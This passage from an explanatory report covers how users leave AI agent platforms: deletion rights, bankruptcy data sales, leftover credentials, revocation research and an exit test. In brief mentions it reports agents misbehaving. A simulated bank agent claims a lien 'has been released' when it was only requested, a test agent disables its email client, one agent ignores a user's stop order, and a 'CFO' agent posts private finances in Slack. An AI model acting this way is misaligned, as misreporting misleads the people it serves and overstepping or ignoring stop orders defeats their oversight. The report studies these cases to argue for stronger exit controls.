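The block on the account deletion page instructed an AI to tell users who had lost their phone or number about the waiting periods, and not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account by hand. It added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." If a user mentioned a lawyer or a court, another block, on the page about reporting and blocking, barred the AI from referring to privacy laws such as the GDPR, even if the user had brought those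 laws up.

WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had made them appear in the pages. A spokesperson said the company wanted its chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026) reports that WIRED checked the archived pages itself and found the same instructions. All 102 blocks had disappeared by 18 October.

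The reply is a fair defense of the block about lawyers, since a chatbot that interprets the law could mislead people badly, but it doesn't explain the block about regulators. Telling someone that a regulator exists is ordinary customer information, and WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe includes it. Under Article 12(4) of the GDPR, a company that doesn't act on a request must tell the person that they can complain to a regulator. If a locked-out user in Europe asks the chatbot to delete their account, that may well count as such a request.

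The notes don't show what the chatbot told any particular user. WhatsApp said the bug was that the public could see the notes, so their removal doesn't show that it changed the chatbot's instructions. People who want data deleted can use a support chatbot to find the right form, but they should send the request itself in writing to the company's privacy contact.

### The right to erasure in the EU

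Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have a company erase their personal data in several situations. The simplest for someone leaving an agent platform is that the company no longer needs the data for the purpose it was collected for. For example, a platform that copied a mailbox to write a daily digest no longer needs the copy once the user leaves. This ground applies whether the platform relied on consent or on a contract, so the user doesn't have to find out which.

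The company must act without undue delay, and it has the same deadline to respond as for a portability request. It can refuse if it needs the data, for example, to comply with an EU or national law, to defend itself in a legal dispute or to protect freedom of expression. Friends whose emails the agent copied have the same right even if they never used the platform, but they may not know that it has their data.

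Under Article 19, the company must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also name those recipients if the person asks. The platform's subcontractors must delete their copies when it instructs them to. But when an agent has sent a passport number to a hotel, the hotel has its own reasons for keeping it, perhaps including a legal duty to register guests. It is also unclear whether the platform or the user counts as having disclosed the number.

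A good request lists the kinds of copy to be deleted, including the index, memory, logs and subcontractors' copies. It should also ask for the names of the recipients, because the platform may no longer know where it sent the data once it has erased its records. Finally, it should ask when the last backup will expire.

Regulators have found that many companies handle these requests badly. In a 2025 review coordinated by the European Data Protection Board, 32 authorities questioned hundreds of organizations about the right to erasure. Recurring problems included a lack of internal procedures, uncertainty about how long to keep data, and difficulty with backups. Some organizations anonymized data instead of deleting it, using methods too weak to prevent people from being identified.

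Companies can also ask for too much proof of identity. In 2020 the Irish regulator reprimanded the discount site Groupon for demanding a copy of an identity document before it would erase a customer's data, although customers hadn't needed one to open an account. An agent platform has good reason to check who is asking, because an impostor could get someone's records destroyed, but signing in and confirming by email should be enough for most users.

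### California's deletion rights and AB 656

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to have a business delete the personal information it collected from them. The business has 45 days to comply and can extend that by another 45. It must also pass the request on to its service providers. It can leave data in a backup until it next restores or uses that backup.

The right is narrower than Article 17 in two ways that matter for agents. First, it covers only information the business collected *from* the consumer. A platform would struggle to argue that this excludes mail it fetched with the user's permission, but it has a better case for excluding the conclusions its agent drew. Second, the exceptions are broader and include some internal uses that consumers would reasonably expect.

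The Act also covers a business only if its annual revenue exceeds about $26.6 million, if it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Instinct, which is valued at $2.5 billion, is free to use and says it doesn't sell users' information, so it could hold thousands of complete inboxes and still fall outside the law.

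California also has a website where people can send one deletion request to every registered data broker, and brokers had to start processing those requests in August 2026. The website doesn't help here because data brokers sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, and an agent platform deals directly with its users.

Assembly Bill 656, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires social media platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue to provide a clear button for deleting an account. The platforms may not obstruct people who use it. Since the law took effect on 1 January 2026, pressing the button has also counted as a request to delete the person's data under the Consumer Privacy Act.

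Vo needed that last rule, but AB 656 doesn't cover agent platforms. The law requires Meta to provide the button for Facebook but not for Muse. Moltbook is harder to classify. It looks like a social network and its owner has ample revenue, but the law was written for people who interact with each other, and Moltbook's members are supposed to be software.

### When a court stops a deletion

A court can order a company to keep data that it is willing to delete. In their copyright case against OpenAI, the New York Times and other publishers argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, federal magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output data that it would otherwise delete.

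Someone who deleted a ChatGPT conversation on 20 May would normally have expected it to be gone by 19 June, but a court order required OpenAI to keep it. The order covered consumer accounts and most business use of OpenAI's API, but not its enterprise and education products or customers with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

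OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. It went back to deleting data within 30 days but still had to keep what it had already set aside, so some conversations that people deleted that summer remained stored after that date. OpenAI's current help page doesn't mention this, but it lists a general exception for data that the law requires or permits the company to keep.

The conflict is sharper for users in Europe. The GDPR's exception for legal duties refers to duties under EU or national law, so an American court order doesn't qualify on its own. A company would more plausibly rely on the separate exception for legal claims. That exception covers only data the company needs for the claim, so in a lawsuit over newspaper articles it may not cover millions of conversations about recipes and homework.

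A preservation order is temporary, and a judge can narrow it. But a company might use a legal exception to deletion as a reason to keep everything. When a platform refuses to delete something, the user should ask which data it is keeping, under which law and until when.

### Data inside a trained model

Training slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, in response to each example. No single weight holds Ana's email, so there is no record to delete, but the model may still be able to reproduce the email. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the language model GPT-2 to output hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

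The reliable way to remove data from a trained model is to train it again without that data, which is very expensive for a large model. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the data into, for example, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. If all of Ana's messages are in one part, removing them means retraining one model out of 20, or about 5% of the work. If 100 of her messages were scattered at random, they would land in nearly all 20 parts, and nearly every model would need retraining. The developer therefore has to group the data by person from the start. Splitting the data also tends to make the combined model less accurate. Leading language models are not trained this way.

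Other methods adjust a finished model so that it stops producing particular information, but they can hide the information without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models that had been adjusted to forget certain texts. With some methods, the models retained about 21% of that knowledge on average. The figure rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the models with quantization, a routine step that stores each weight less precisely.

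Regulators can go further than an individual request. Everalbum, a photo storage app, promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. In 2021 the FTC required the company to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that a regulator could order a company to erase a model it had trained unlawfully. Destroying a small company's facial recognition software is much easier than destroying a language model that millions of people use, and no regulator has yet ordered a company to destroy such a language model over one person's mail.

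If a user requests deletion while the company is still assembling its training data, the company can remove their messages in minutes. Once it has trained a model on those messages, most users can at best expect the company to leave their data out of the next one.

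## When the platform is sold, closed or bankrupt

Someone who connects a mailbox to an agent platform chooses one company to hold their mail. If the owners sell that company, the mail, the access tokens and the contract may all pass to a buyer the person would never have chosen. If the company closes, there may be nobody left to answer a deletion request.

The best-documented recent example is Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. The dispute is about conversations rather than account access, because Character.AI isn't an agent platform, but the same rules would apply to a US agent platform that went bankrupt.

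### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company sell its assets under a court's supervision. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company wanted to sell its platform along with private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The sale would include IP addresses, location data and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. Children had told its "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. According to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), the chatbot told people who asked about privacy that it wouldn't share anything "unless you give the okay".

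Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, without the app or the users' data. On 14 November, Character.AI chose an opening bidder for the rest, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before, which offered $10 million. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer confidential, but *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026) reports that it named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, under pressure from the court.

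*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes a signed contract under which Character.AI's promises to the buyer about users' consent and age checks would lapse as soon as the sale closed. The deal required a court order that let the chats move without fresh consent and freed the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. The buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules after the sale.

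In November, 42 attorneys general from both parties asked the court to reject the sale terms and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. They argued that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor deletion requests, and could resell the data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Character.AI had told users in its policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

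Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Adults' accounts and chat histories will move to the buyer with the platform, but the accounts of users under 18 and their associated data will not. The court still has to approve the sale at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close it around 31 December.

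Excluding minors' data from the sale met one of the states' demands, and the price still tripled. But it is unclear what Character.AI will do with that data once it no longer runs a platform, or whether the exclusion covers someone who chatted at 16 and is now 19. The exclusion may also miss children who gave a false age. The sale includes the AI models, and *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) points out that deleting the chats would leave the models unchanged. In 2022 the FTC ordered the weight-loss company WW International to destroy models built with data from children under 13, the remedy it had used against Everalbum the year before.

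Users themselves had little chance to object. According to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), objections to the sale had to reach the court in Wilmington in writing by 18 November, with copies to several sets of lawyers. Character.AI had filed the signed contract only two days earlier. After the auction, people could still object to changes in the contract, but apparently not to the winner if it had been an opening bidder.

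### How US bankruptcy law protects personal data

Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell its property with the court's approval, and since 2005 it has limited sales of personal data. According to the text in vLex's *11 U.S.C. § 363 Use, Sale, Or Lease of Property*, the limit applies only if the company had told people, in a policy in force on the day it filed for bankruptcy, that it would not transfer their identifiable information to unaffiliated parties. It may then sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves it after a hearing with a consumer privacy ombudsman. The court must consider the circumstances of the sale and can't approve it if someone shows that it would violate another law.

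A company can therefore avoid the limit by writing a permissive policy. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains that Character.AI claimed it needed no ombudsman because its policy allowed the transfer. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, noted that the company had updated the policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer. But a version from August 2025 already allowed the company to "disclose certain information" in a sale, so the July update may not have created that permission.

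The judge did not require an ombudsman, but encouraged Character.AI to consider one. An ombudsman independently advises the court on the privacy consumers would lose or gain, and on alternatives that would reduce the harm. The US Trustee appointed Lucy L. Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November, 13 days before the auction. civic-source's *§ 332. Consumer privacy ombudsman* shows that the ombudsman may speak at the hearing and must give the court information. The ombudsman cannot block the sale.

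This protection covers customer lists better than mailboxes. The Code's definition of identifiable information starts with details, such as a name or email address, that a person gave the company to obtain a product or service. If an agent platform went bankrupt, the definition would cover its user's contact details but probably not those of a friend whose emails the agent had copied, because the friend gave the platform nothing.

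Courts have an older model for conditions on such sales. Toysmart, an online toy shop mostly owned by Disney, had promised never to share its customers' information, then tried to sell it after failing in 2000. The FTC sued. The proposed settlement allowed Toysmart to sell the information only with the whole business, to a buyer in a related market that would follow Toysmart's privacy policy and get customers' consent before materially changing it. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid to have the customer list destroyed. *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019) describes these conditions as still the template for sales that violate a privacy policy. The Character.AI contract did not meet them because it didn't bind the buyer to the old policy.

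A bankruptcy court can free a buyer from claims against the old company, but Jimerson Firm's *Free and Clear Does Not Mean Free of Every Obligation* (2026) notes that the buyer's use of data may still depend on privacy policies and regulation. For example, a California law in force since 2025 requires a buyer to honor the choices of people who had told the old company not to sell or share their information. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at EPIC, therefore overstated things a little when she called bankruptcy "kind of a 'get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge' situation", quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. Her remark is more accurate about incentives. Bradley's *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts* argues that a healthy company may hold back from exploiting private data for fear of lawsuits or a bad reputation, but a failing company has less reason to care.

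### 23andMe

The DNA testing company 23andMe, which had about 15 million customers, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. The court had an ombudsman appointed, and more than two dozen states sued to stop the company from selling genetic data without each customer's consent. The drug company Regeneron first won the auction with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then won a second round with a bid of $305 million. The judge approved that sale in June 2025.

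TTAM agreed to follow 23andMe's existing privacy policies and to keep letting customers delete their data. Customers received notice before the sale closed. By the time of the approval hearing, about 1.9 million, or roughly one in eight, had requested deletion. Evidently a buyer will still pay for a database when customers can delete their data from it, though TTAM may be unusual because its founder wanted 23andMe back.

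The states wanted TTAM to get every customer's consent, but the judge did not require it. That favors the buyer, since most people don't respond to requests for consent, and customers who have died or changed email address can't. However, requiring consent could have left the company with too little data to attract a buyer that would keep the service running. Customers should at least get clear notice and time to delete their data before a sale closes.

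### Moltbook after Meta

Company sales usually involve no bankruptcy judge or ombudsman. If a buyer acquires the company itself, and not just its assets, the same legal entity still holds the data, so it may have nothing to transfer and no reason to ask users for consent.

After Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in March 2026, the platform adopted terms that made users solely responsible for whatever their agents did or failed to do. If an agent posted a false accusation about a local business, for example, the agent's user might have to pay for the harm under those terms, though a court could still hold Moltbook to duties it can't waive by contract.

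It is unclear whether existing users had to accept the terms before their agents could continue, or whether Meta offered to delete the data of those who refused. Before the sale, Moltbook had no way to delete an account. In the United States, people who keep using a service after reasonable notice of new terms can often be bound by them. But an agent may keep posting on a schedule when its owner hasn't opened the site for months, and it would be unfair to count those posts as the owner's agreement. Someone who objects to the terms should stop the agent first, then write to Meta to refuse them and request deletion.

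### Credentials held by a company that no longer exists

A sale doesn't normally change the platform's access to a user's connected services. If the buyer takes over the app's registration, the existing refresh tokens can keep working, and the user may see the same name in the list of connected apps.

A closure can also leave the access you granted in place. If the staff shut down the servers and destroy the data, nobody can use the tokens, even though Google still lists the app. But someone who obtains an old backup containing the tokens and the app's own credentials could read mailboxes, as the attacker who broke into Context.ai probably could. Google normally cancels a refresh token after six months without use, but many API keys never expire. If a platform closed on 31 December, its unused refresh tokens would expire by about the end of June, but a thief who used one in May would keep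 it valid for longer.

Someone who buys a failed company's domain can also gain access to its former employees' accounts. In *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw* (2025), Dylan Ayrey of the security company Truffle Security described buying a defunct start-up's domain and recreating its employees' email addresses with Google. Ayrey couldn't read the old emails, but could use "Sign in with Google" to enter the former employees' accounts on services including ChatGPT, Slack, Notion, Zoom and a personnel system. Those services identified users by email address and domain, which hadn't changed.

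Google also sends each service a unique number for every user, which would be different for a recreated account. Ayrey reported that some services didn't rely on this number because it had changed for a small share of genuine users, about 0.04% of logins at one large company. Google disputed that the number was unreliable. It first declined to fix the problem, then reopened the report in December 2024 and paid Ayrey $1,337. Google advised services to use the unique number and companies to close their outside accounts before giving up a domain.

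Ayrey found more than 100,000 domains of failed start-ups for sale and estimated that they could lead to over 10 million accounts, assuming ten employees per start-up and ten services per employee. The estimate isn't a count of accounts anyone could enter, but even one successful login could be serious. If a failed agent platform's support staff discussed users' problems in Slack, whoever bought the domain might be able to read those conversations.

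Someone who joined an agent platform with a work address at a start-up faces a more direct danger if the start-up fails. A stranger who buys the start-up's domain might sign in to the agent as that person, then reach the agent's memory and any personal accounts still connected to it. People can reduce this risk by changing the sign-in address on their agent account, or closing the account, before they leave a job.

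### Who can end access after the staff have gone

Users can still revoke access at each connected service without the platform's help, but once the platform's staff have left, nobody there can send revocation requests to those services.

| Who acts | What they can end | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Grants, keys, passwords and sessions at each service | The user has to know that the company has closed |
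| The platform's last administrator or a bankruptcy trustee | All Google grants together, by deleting the app's registration with Google | Doesn't cancel API keys or change passwords |
| The connected service | Every grant to the app | Has to learn of the closure, and can't delete the platform's copies |

Users should act before a sale closes, but the company may not answer a deletion request in time. Under California's 45-day deadline, for example, a request sent to Character.AI on 5 December might not be answered until 19 January, almost three weeks after the expected closing. Anyone who wants their chats deleted should use the delete controls now, send a written request as well, and keep proof of both. If the sale closes before the company answers, they should send the request to the buyer too, since the old company may no longer control the data.

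A company selling its platform should have to notify users before the sale, name the buyer, and finish deletions already requested before handing anything over. A company closing its platform should cancel every token, destroy its copies, and keep its domain until it has closed the accounts tied to that domain. A bankrupt company may have no money for this, so the court should set aside the cost before paying creditors. Creditors would receive slightly less, but a company shouldn't be able to leave the risk with its users.

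The buyer should have to follow the old privacy policy, including past opt-outs and unfinished deletion requests, until a user agrees to something else. For agent platforms, the buyer should also have to ask users before using any credentials it inherits. It would lose some customers who never answer, but silence is weak evidence that they want the buyer to read their email.

Connected services are in the best position to enforce that last duty because they can refuse the tokens. Google's developer policy already requires apps that read Gmail to get users' explicit consent before transferring that data in a merger or sale. Google could support this rule by suspending an app's grants when the app changes owners and asking each user whether to renew them. It would need companies to report sales and closures, and it could miss an unannounced share purchase. Services can cut off some abandoned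 apps without a report by cancelling grants to any app that no longer has a working contact.

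## Checking that an exit is complete

After revoking an agent's access and requesting deletion, users still have to check whether both took effect. Connected services list which apps have access and which sessions are open, bank statements show new charges, and any new message from the agent shows that something is still running. But users can't see the platform's backups and logs or the copies its subcontractors hold, so they have to rely on what the platform tells them about those.

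### When a revocation is complete

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested how far a withdrawal of permission can get through a system without taking effect. In their set-up, agents reach files and databases through gateways, checkpoints that each keep a local copy of the agent's permission. A withdrawal goes through six stages.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
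| C0 | The server that issued the permission has recorded the withdrawal |
| C1 | That server has queued a signed notice |
| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified the notice and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the agent and has returned a receipt |
| C5 | No action under the old permission has gone through any gateway during a set period |

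Liu and colleagues call a revocation complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold. A notice can reach C3 and still fail because one gateway never receives it and lets an action through. The evidence up to C3 is the same as for a revocation that worked, so a check that stops there will miss the failure.

The researchers created this failure on 16 cloud machines. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent signed notices to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. Both receivers accepted and stored the notice, but a firewall rule kept one of them from passing it on. Keycloak had already marked the notice as delivered, so nothing triggered a resend. The researchers then sent 225 requests to create a file or a database record, and checked the files and the database directly instead of relying on the gateways' responses. The four gateways that had not received the notice let through all 112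 requests that reached them, and every one took effect. When the researchers removed the firewall rule, no requests got through.

All 30 rounds gave this result, as did 30 more on a second set of machines. The proportion was about half because the researchers chose to cut off half of the gateways, so it doesn't measure how often real services fail.

They also ran a live agent, built on GPT-4.1 mini, and withdrew its permission after its first action. When notice of the withdrawal reached the gateways, they refused all 31 further actions the agent tried over 20 runs. When the notice stopped at C3, all 344 of the agent's further calls went through, and 145 of them changed a file or database. The agent completed only 4 of its 60 tasks, so the experiment shows what an outdated permission allows but not how a capable agent would use it.

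Someone who removes an app in their Google settings sees roughly C0 and does not get the receipts for C4. They can approximate C5 by checking whether the agent learns anything new. In the experiment, a forbidden action left a file behind, but an agent that reads an email leaves no such trace. The user can instead plant a message in the mailbox with information found nowhere else, then check whether the agent knows it.

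Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), a technical note from the RISU Institute, covers the wider problem of verifying what a retired agent leaves behind. According to Zhu and Wang, Lee's framework sorts the evidence into authority, execution, commitments and operational state, and checks it against a specification declared beforehand. For a personal agent, these categories would roughly be valid credentials, running tasks, unfinished bookings and stored memory. Without a standard set beforehand, people can talk themselves into accepting whatever evidence the platform offers. But the verifier only judges the evidence it receives and can't shut anything down.

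### The exit test

A user or an auditor could follow these steps:

1. List every grant, key, password and device permission, and save screenshots.
2. Put a marked item in each connected account and leave it overnight.
3. Ask the agent about a different item in each account, to confirm that it can read them.
4. Revoke the access at each connected service and note the time.
5. Plant a new marked item within the hour, and another the next day.
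6. Ask the agent about all the marked items in a new conversation.
7. Check each service's list of apps, keys and sessions.
8. Request deletion, wait until the platform's stated period has passed, and file an access request.

The list in step 1 should record every grant separately, because an agent that loses one grant can keep its access through another. For example, two other agents had let the booking agent into the same mailbox. *ResidualAuth* (2026) illustrates that an agent's current abilities don't show whether it has a second grant.

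Agents on one platform can also share connections. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes a "CFO" agent that Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up to report on his personal bank accounts to him alone. It posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses in his company's Slack, which it could reach because Mac had connected Slack to one of his agents and all of them used the same connections. Someone leaving should therefore list the connections of the whole platform account. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments, so the list should be made on the day of leaving.

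The user should save all this before deleting anything, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also advises for repairing a compromised agent.

Each marked item should contain a random six-digit code and an invented fact, such as "Aunt Perpetua has taken up beekeeping". An agent that had never seen the code would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. The invented fact helps detect a memory note that leaves out the code. Every item needs its own code so a correct answer shows which account it came from, and the user should keep the codes on paper, where the agent can't read them. Step 3 uses a different item because anything the agent repeats in a chat stays in that chat.

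Open questions, such as "What was the reference in my email about Perpetua?", are much more useful than asking the agent whether it has deleted everything. In the simulated bank in *Bank-World* (2026), an agent told a customer that the bank's claim on a car title "has been released" when the agent had only asked a department to release it. In *Agents of Chaos*, a set of adversarial tests, an agent that had no tool for deleting emails disabled its email client instead.

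An agent that recalls only items from before the cutoff is using a retained copy. If it recalls a later item, it still has access, though possibly through a route other than the connection the user just closed, such as phone notifications or screen captures. Claire Vo accidentally ran a version of this test when the newest email in Instinct's records turned out to predate her disconnection.

OpenClaw users can search their own disk for the codes, much as OX Security did for leftover keys. Reading every file by hand is unrealistic. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) describes one researcher's agent workspace that had 502 memory-related files after 96 active days.

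### Testing six connections

In this illustrative example, Ines, who lives in Ireland, is leaving a cloud agent connected to six of her accounts. On the evening of 1 March, she plants an item marked with a code in each account: an email, a calendar entry, a Slack message to herself, a note, a named wish list at a shop, and a €1 transfer between her own bank accounts with the code as its reference. The next morning, the agent answers all six control questions correctly. She then cuts off its access, plants new items at 10:30 that day and at 10:30 on 3 March, and questions the agent on 4 March.

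| Connection | Cut off on 2 March | Item from 1 March | Item from 2 March | Item from 3 March | Service's own record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail (grant) | 10:00 | Recalled | Not recalled | Not recalled | App gone | Access: pass. Copies: fail |
| Calendar (grant) | 10:05 | Recalled | Recalled | Not recalled | App gone | Access: pass, after a delay. Copies: fail |
| Slack (grant) | 10:10 | Not recalled | Not recalled | Not recalled | App gone | Pass |
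| Notes app (API key) | 10:15 | Recalled | Recalled | Recalled | Another key, last used on 4 March at 7:00 | Access: fail. Copies: unclear |
| Shop (saved password) | 10:20 | Not recalled | Not recalled | Not recalled | An old session still open | Access: fail. Copies: pass |
| Bank (read-only) | 10:25 | Not recalled | Not recalled | Not recalled | Platform gone | Pass |

The Gmail results clearly fit a retained copy. The calendar service kept accepting the agent's old token for a while after Ines removed the app, so the agent could read the entry she added at 10:30. The token had expired by the next day.

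Ines had created two keys for the notes app and deleted only one. As long as the other key works, the agent may be fetching the old notes again each time she asks about them, so she can't tell whether the platform also has copies. At the shop, she changed her password but didn't sign out the open sessions. The agent hadn't used its session since, so she wouldn't have found the problem just by asking it questions.

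She deletes the second key, signs out every session at the shop, and adds another note. On 6 March she uses the platform's deletion tool. She closes the account the next day, and the platform promises to delete everything within 30 days.

| Date | Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Asks about the new note and the older ones | Recalls only the older ones | Access: pass. Copies: fail |
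| 6 March | Asks about every marked item after using the deletion tool | Recalls none | Copies: pass so far |
| 10 April | Reads her card statement and files an access request | No charge since she left | Charges: pass |
| 4 May | Reads the platform's reply | It includes a note that Perpetua keeps bees | Copies: fail |

Ines waited until April to file her access request because an earlier reply could have listed copies that the platform was still on schedule to delete. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to a reply, normally within a month. The reply showed that the platform had deleted the email but not the note its agent wrote from it, so she can now ask it to delete the note too. The platform will presumably keep its correspondence with her, so if the exit is complete, a later reply should list only that correspondence.

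Ines's employer could check a work account more thoroughly. *Google Workspace AI Agent Permissions and Audit Trail* (Ganglani, 2026) recommends that organizations log consent, token use and agents' actions in one timeline, which would show any request that arrived after the cutoff.

### What a pass can't prove

An agent that recalls the code in the marked email gives stronger evidence that your data was kept than an agent that recalls nothing gives that it was deleted. An agent that fetches mail only on request may never have read that email, though it may have kept others. The platform may also have data that the agent can no longer reach, such as a backup. The agent would give the same answers with or without that backup, so questioning it can't reveal whether one exists.

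Deleting an original can leave its contents recoverable from an agent's memory. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) discusses AfterDeleteBench, a benchmark that deletes a fact's source from an agent's memory and then tries to recover the fact. Across 200 pairs of test profiles, the fact was still recoverable 73.5% of the time. Preventing the agent from writing the fact down again did not lower that figure. Deleting everything recorded as coming from the source reduced recovery to zero, but this depends on complete records. Results from another benchmark, K-Bench, show that when developers only stop a model from giving an answer, the information can remain just as easy to recover from what its tools return. Ines's pass on 6 March could have been a case of this.

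The access request reaches further because it covers data the agent doesn't use. It still depends on the platform searching thoroughly and answering truthfully.

### Receipts, audits and inspections

A deletion receipt would be a digitally signed statement from the platform of what it deleted, when, and what it kept. A platform can sign a false statement, so the receipt wouldn't prove the deletion. But if a copy of the data turned up later, the user would have a statement that the platform couldn't deny signing.

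The closest proposals address related problems. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular permission has ended, which anyone can verify offline, but it doesn't cover deletion. *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that no deployed standard lets outsiders verify an agent's history or stored memory without trusting its operator. It proposes a log that can be added to but not altered, which outside witnesses also sign. Such a log could show that a platform hadn't backdated its record of a deletion, but not that it had found every copy of the data.

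Another approach is to keep the only lasting copy of the encryption key on the user's phone. AI Engineer (2026) summarizes a talk about Bee, an AI assistant that works this way. Before lending the key to a cloud server, the phone checks which software the server is running and whether that software appears in a public log. A user who is leaving could destroy the key without relying on the platform. However, the check doesn't rule out bugs in the software that could leak decrypted text.

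Unlike users, outside auditors can search the platform's indexes, logs and backups for the marked items. They can also test many accounts. If a platform fails to delete everything for 2% of the people who leave, one person's test has at most a 2% chance of catching it. An auditor with 100 test accounts would find at least one failure about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), provided the platform can't tell which accounts are tests. The auditor should also check that the agent's registration is gone because, according to South's paper, an agent can lose its access but keep the registration and trust relationships behind it.

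Published material rarely shows that anyone checks whether an exit is complete. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public items about agents, including research papers, and found that 4 clearly described an independent checker and 2 a way to reverse an agent's actions. Developers may have controls they don't publish, but a user choosing a platform can't count on them. *AI Debris* (2026) argues for treating the retirement of an AI system as a stage that regulators can measure, to avoid "paper compliance", though its proposed indicators still need validation.

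Governments have begun to address the records that an inspector would need. South Korea is drafting security guidance for agents that covers audit logs and shutdown tools (Abdullahi, 2026, *South Korea Drafts AI Agent Security Rules*). In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July, would generally require agents authorized to act for a user to keep real-time records of what they do (Fortune, 2026). Such records would help trace where an agent sent someone's data, but they could also become another copy of that data for the platform to delete.

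European data protection authorities can already enter the premises of a company and its subcontractors and examine their equipment. They could find copies that tests from a user's account are unlikely to reveal, such as the transcripts Amazon allegedly kept of children's deleted Alexa recordings. They can't inspect every platform, so a complaint with specific evidence, such as the reply Ines received on 4 May, gives them a reason to inspect a particular one.

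## What an enforceable right to leave should cover

Article 15 of the GDPR let Ines find out what the platform still held about her. No law set a deadline for stopping the agent or made the platform cancel its own tokens at Google. Whether the law should do so depends partly on what leaving is for. Cancellation rules in the United States and Europe already provide much of the protection customers need against paying for things they no longer want. But leaving is also part of human oversight, meaning people's ability to watch, correct and stop an AI system, and for that people need a faster exit than they do for billing.

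### Leaving as a form of oversight

The argument has four steps.

1. People control an agent by instructing it, by approving or rejecting its actions, and by ending its authority over their accounts.
2. Instructions and approvals work through the agent's own software, so a fault in that software can disable them.
3. A connected service can end the agent's authority without using that software.
4. When instructions fail, ending the agent's authority is therefore the control that remains.

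There is good evidence that software faults can disable a user's instructions even when the company isn't hostile. Summer Yue's agent lost her order to wait when the software summarized a long conversation, and it kept issuing commands after she told it to stop. In Khan's tests, some actions went ahead while another was still waiting for approval.

The third step is weaker at services that accept self-contained tokens until they expire, or that can't tell an agent using a saved password from the customer. Most services still have the control, but it is slower than it should be.

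Being able to leave is a form of oversight, even though most complaints call for a correction instead. A person whose agent sends the morning digest an hour early wants to correct the timing, not dismiss the agent. But a correction only works if the agent's software passes it on and the model follows it. Being able to leave also makes corrections more likely, because a company that can lose a customer has more reason to fix the fault.

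Cancelling a card payment and exporting an agent's memory matter for oversight because they affect how hard it is to leave, although neither restrains the agent. Someone who would lose months of memory by leaving may keep an agent that has already sent emails without permission.

If leaving is treated as a form of oversight, the law should require platforms to stop an agent within minutes instead of weeks. This duty should cover free agents as well as paid ones, and platforms shouldn't be able to remove it in their terms of service, because the people who receive the agent's emails also have an interest in someone being able to stop it. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. Article 14 is meant to ensure that the people overseeing these systems can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. An agent that sorts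 mail and books trains normally won't count as high-risk.

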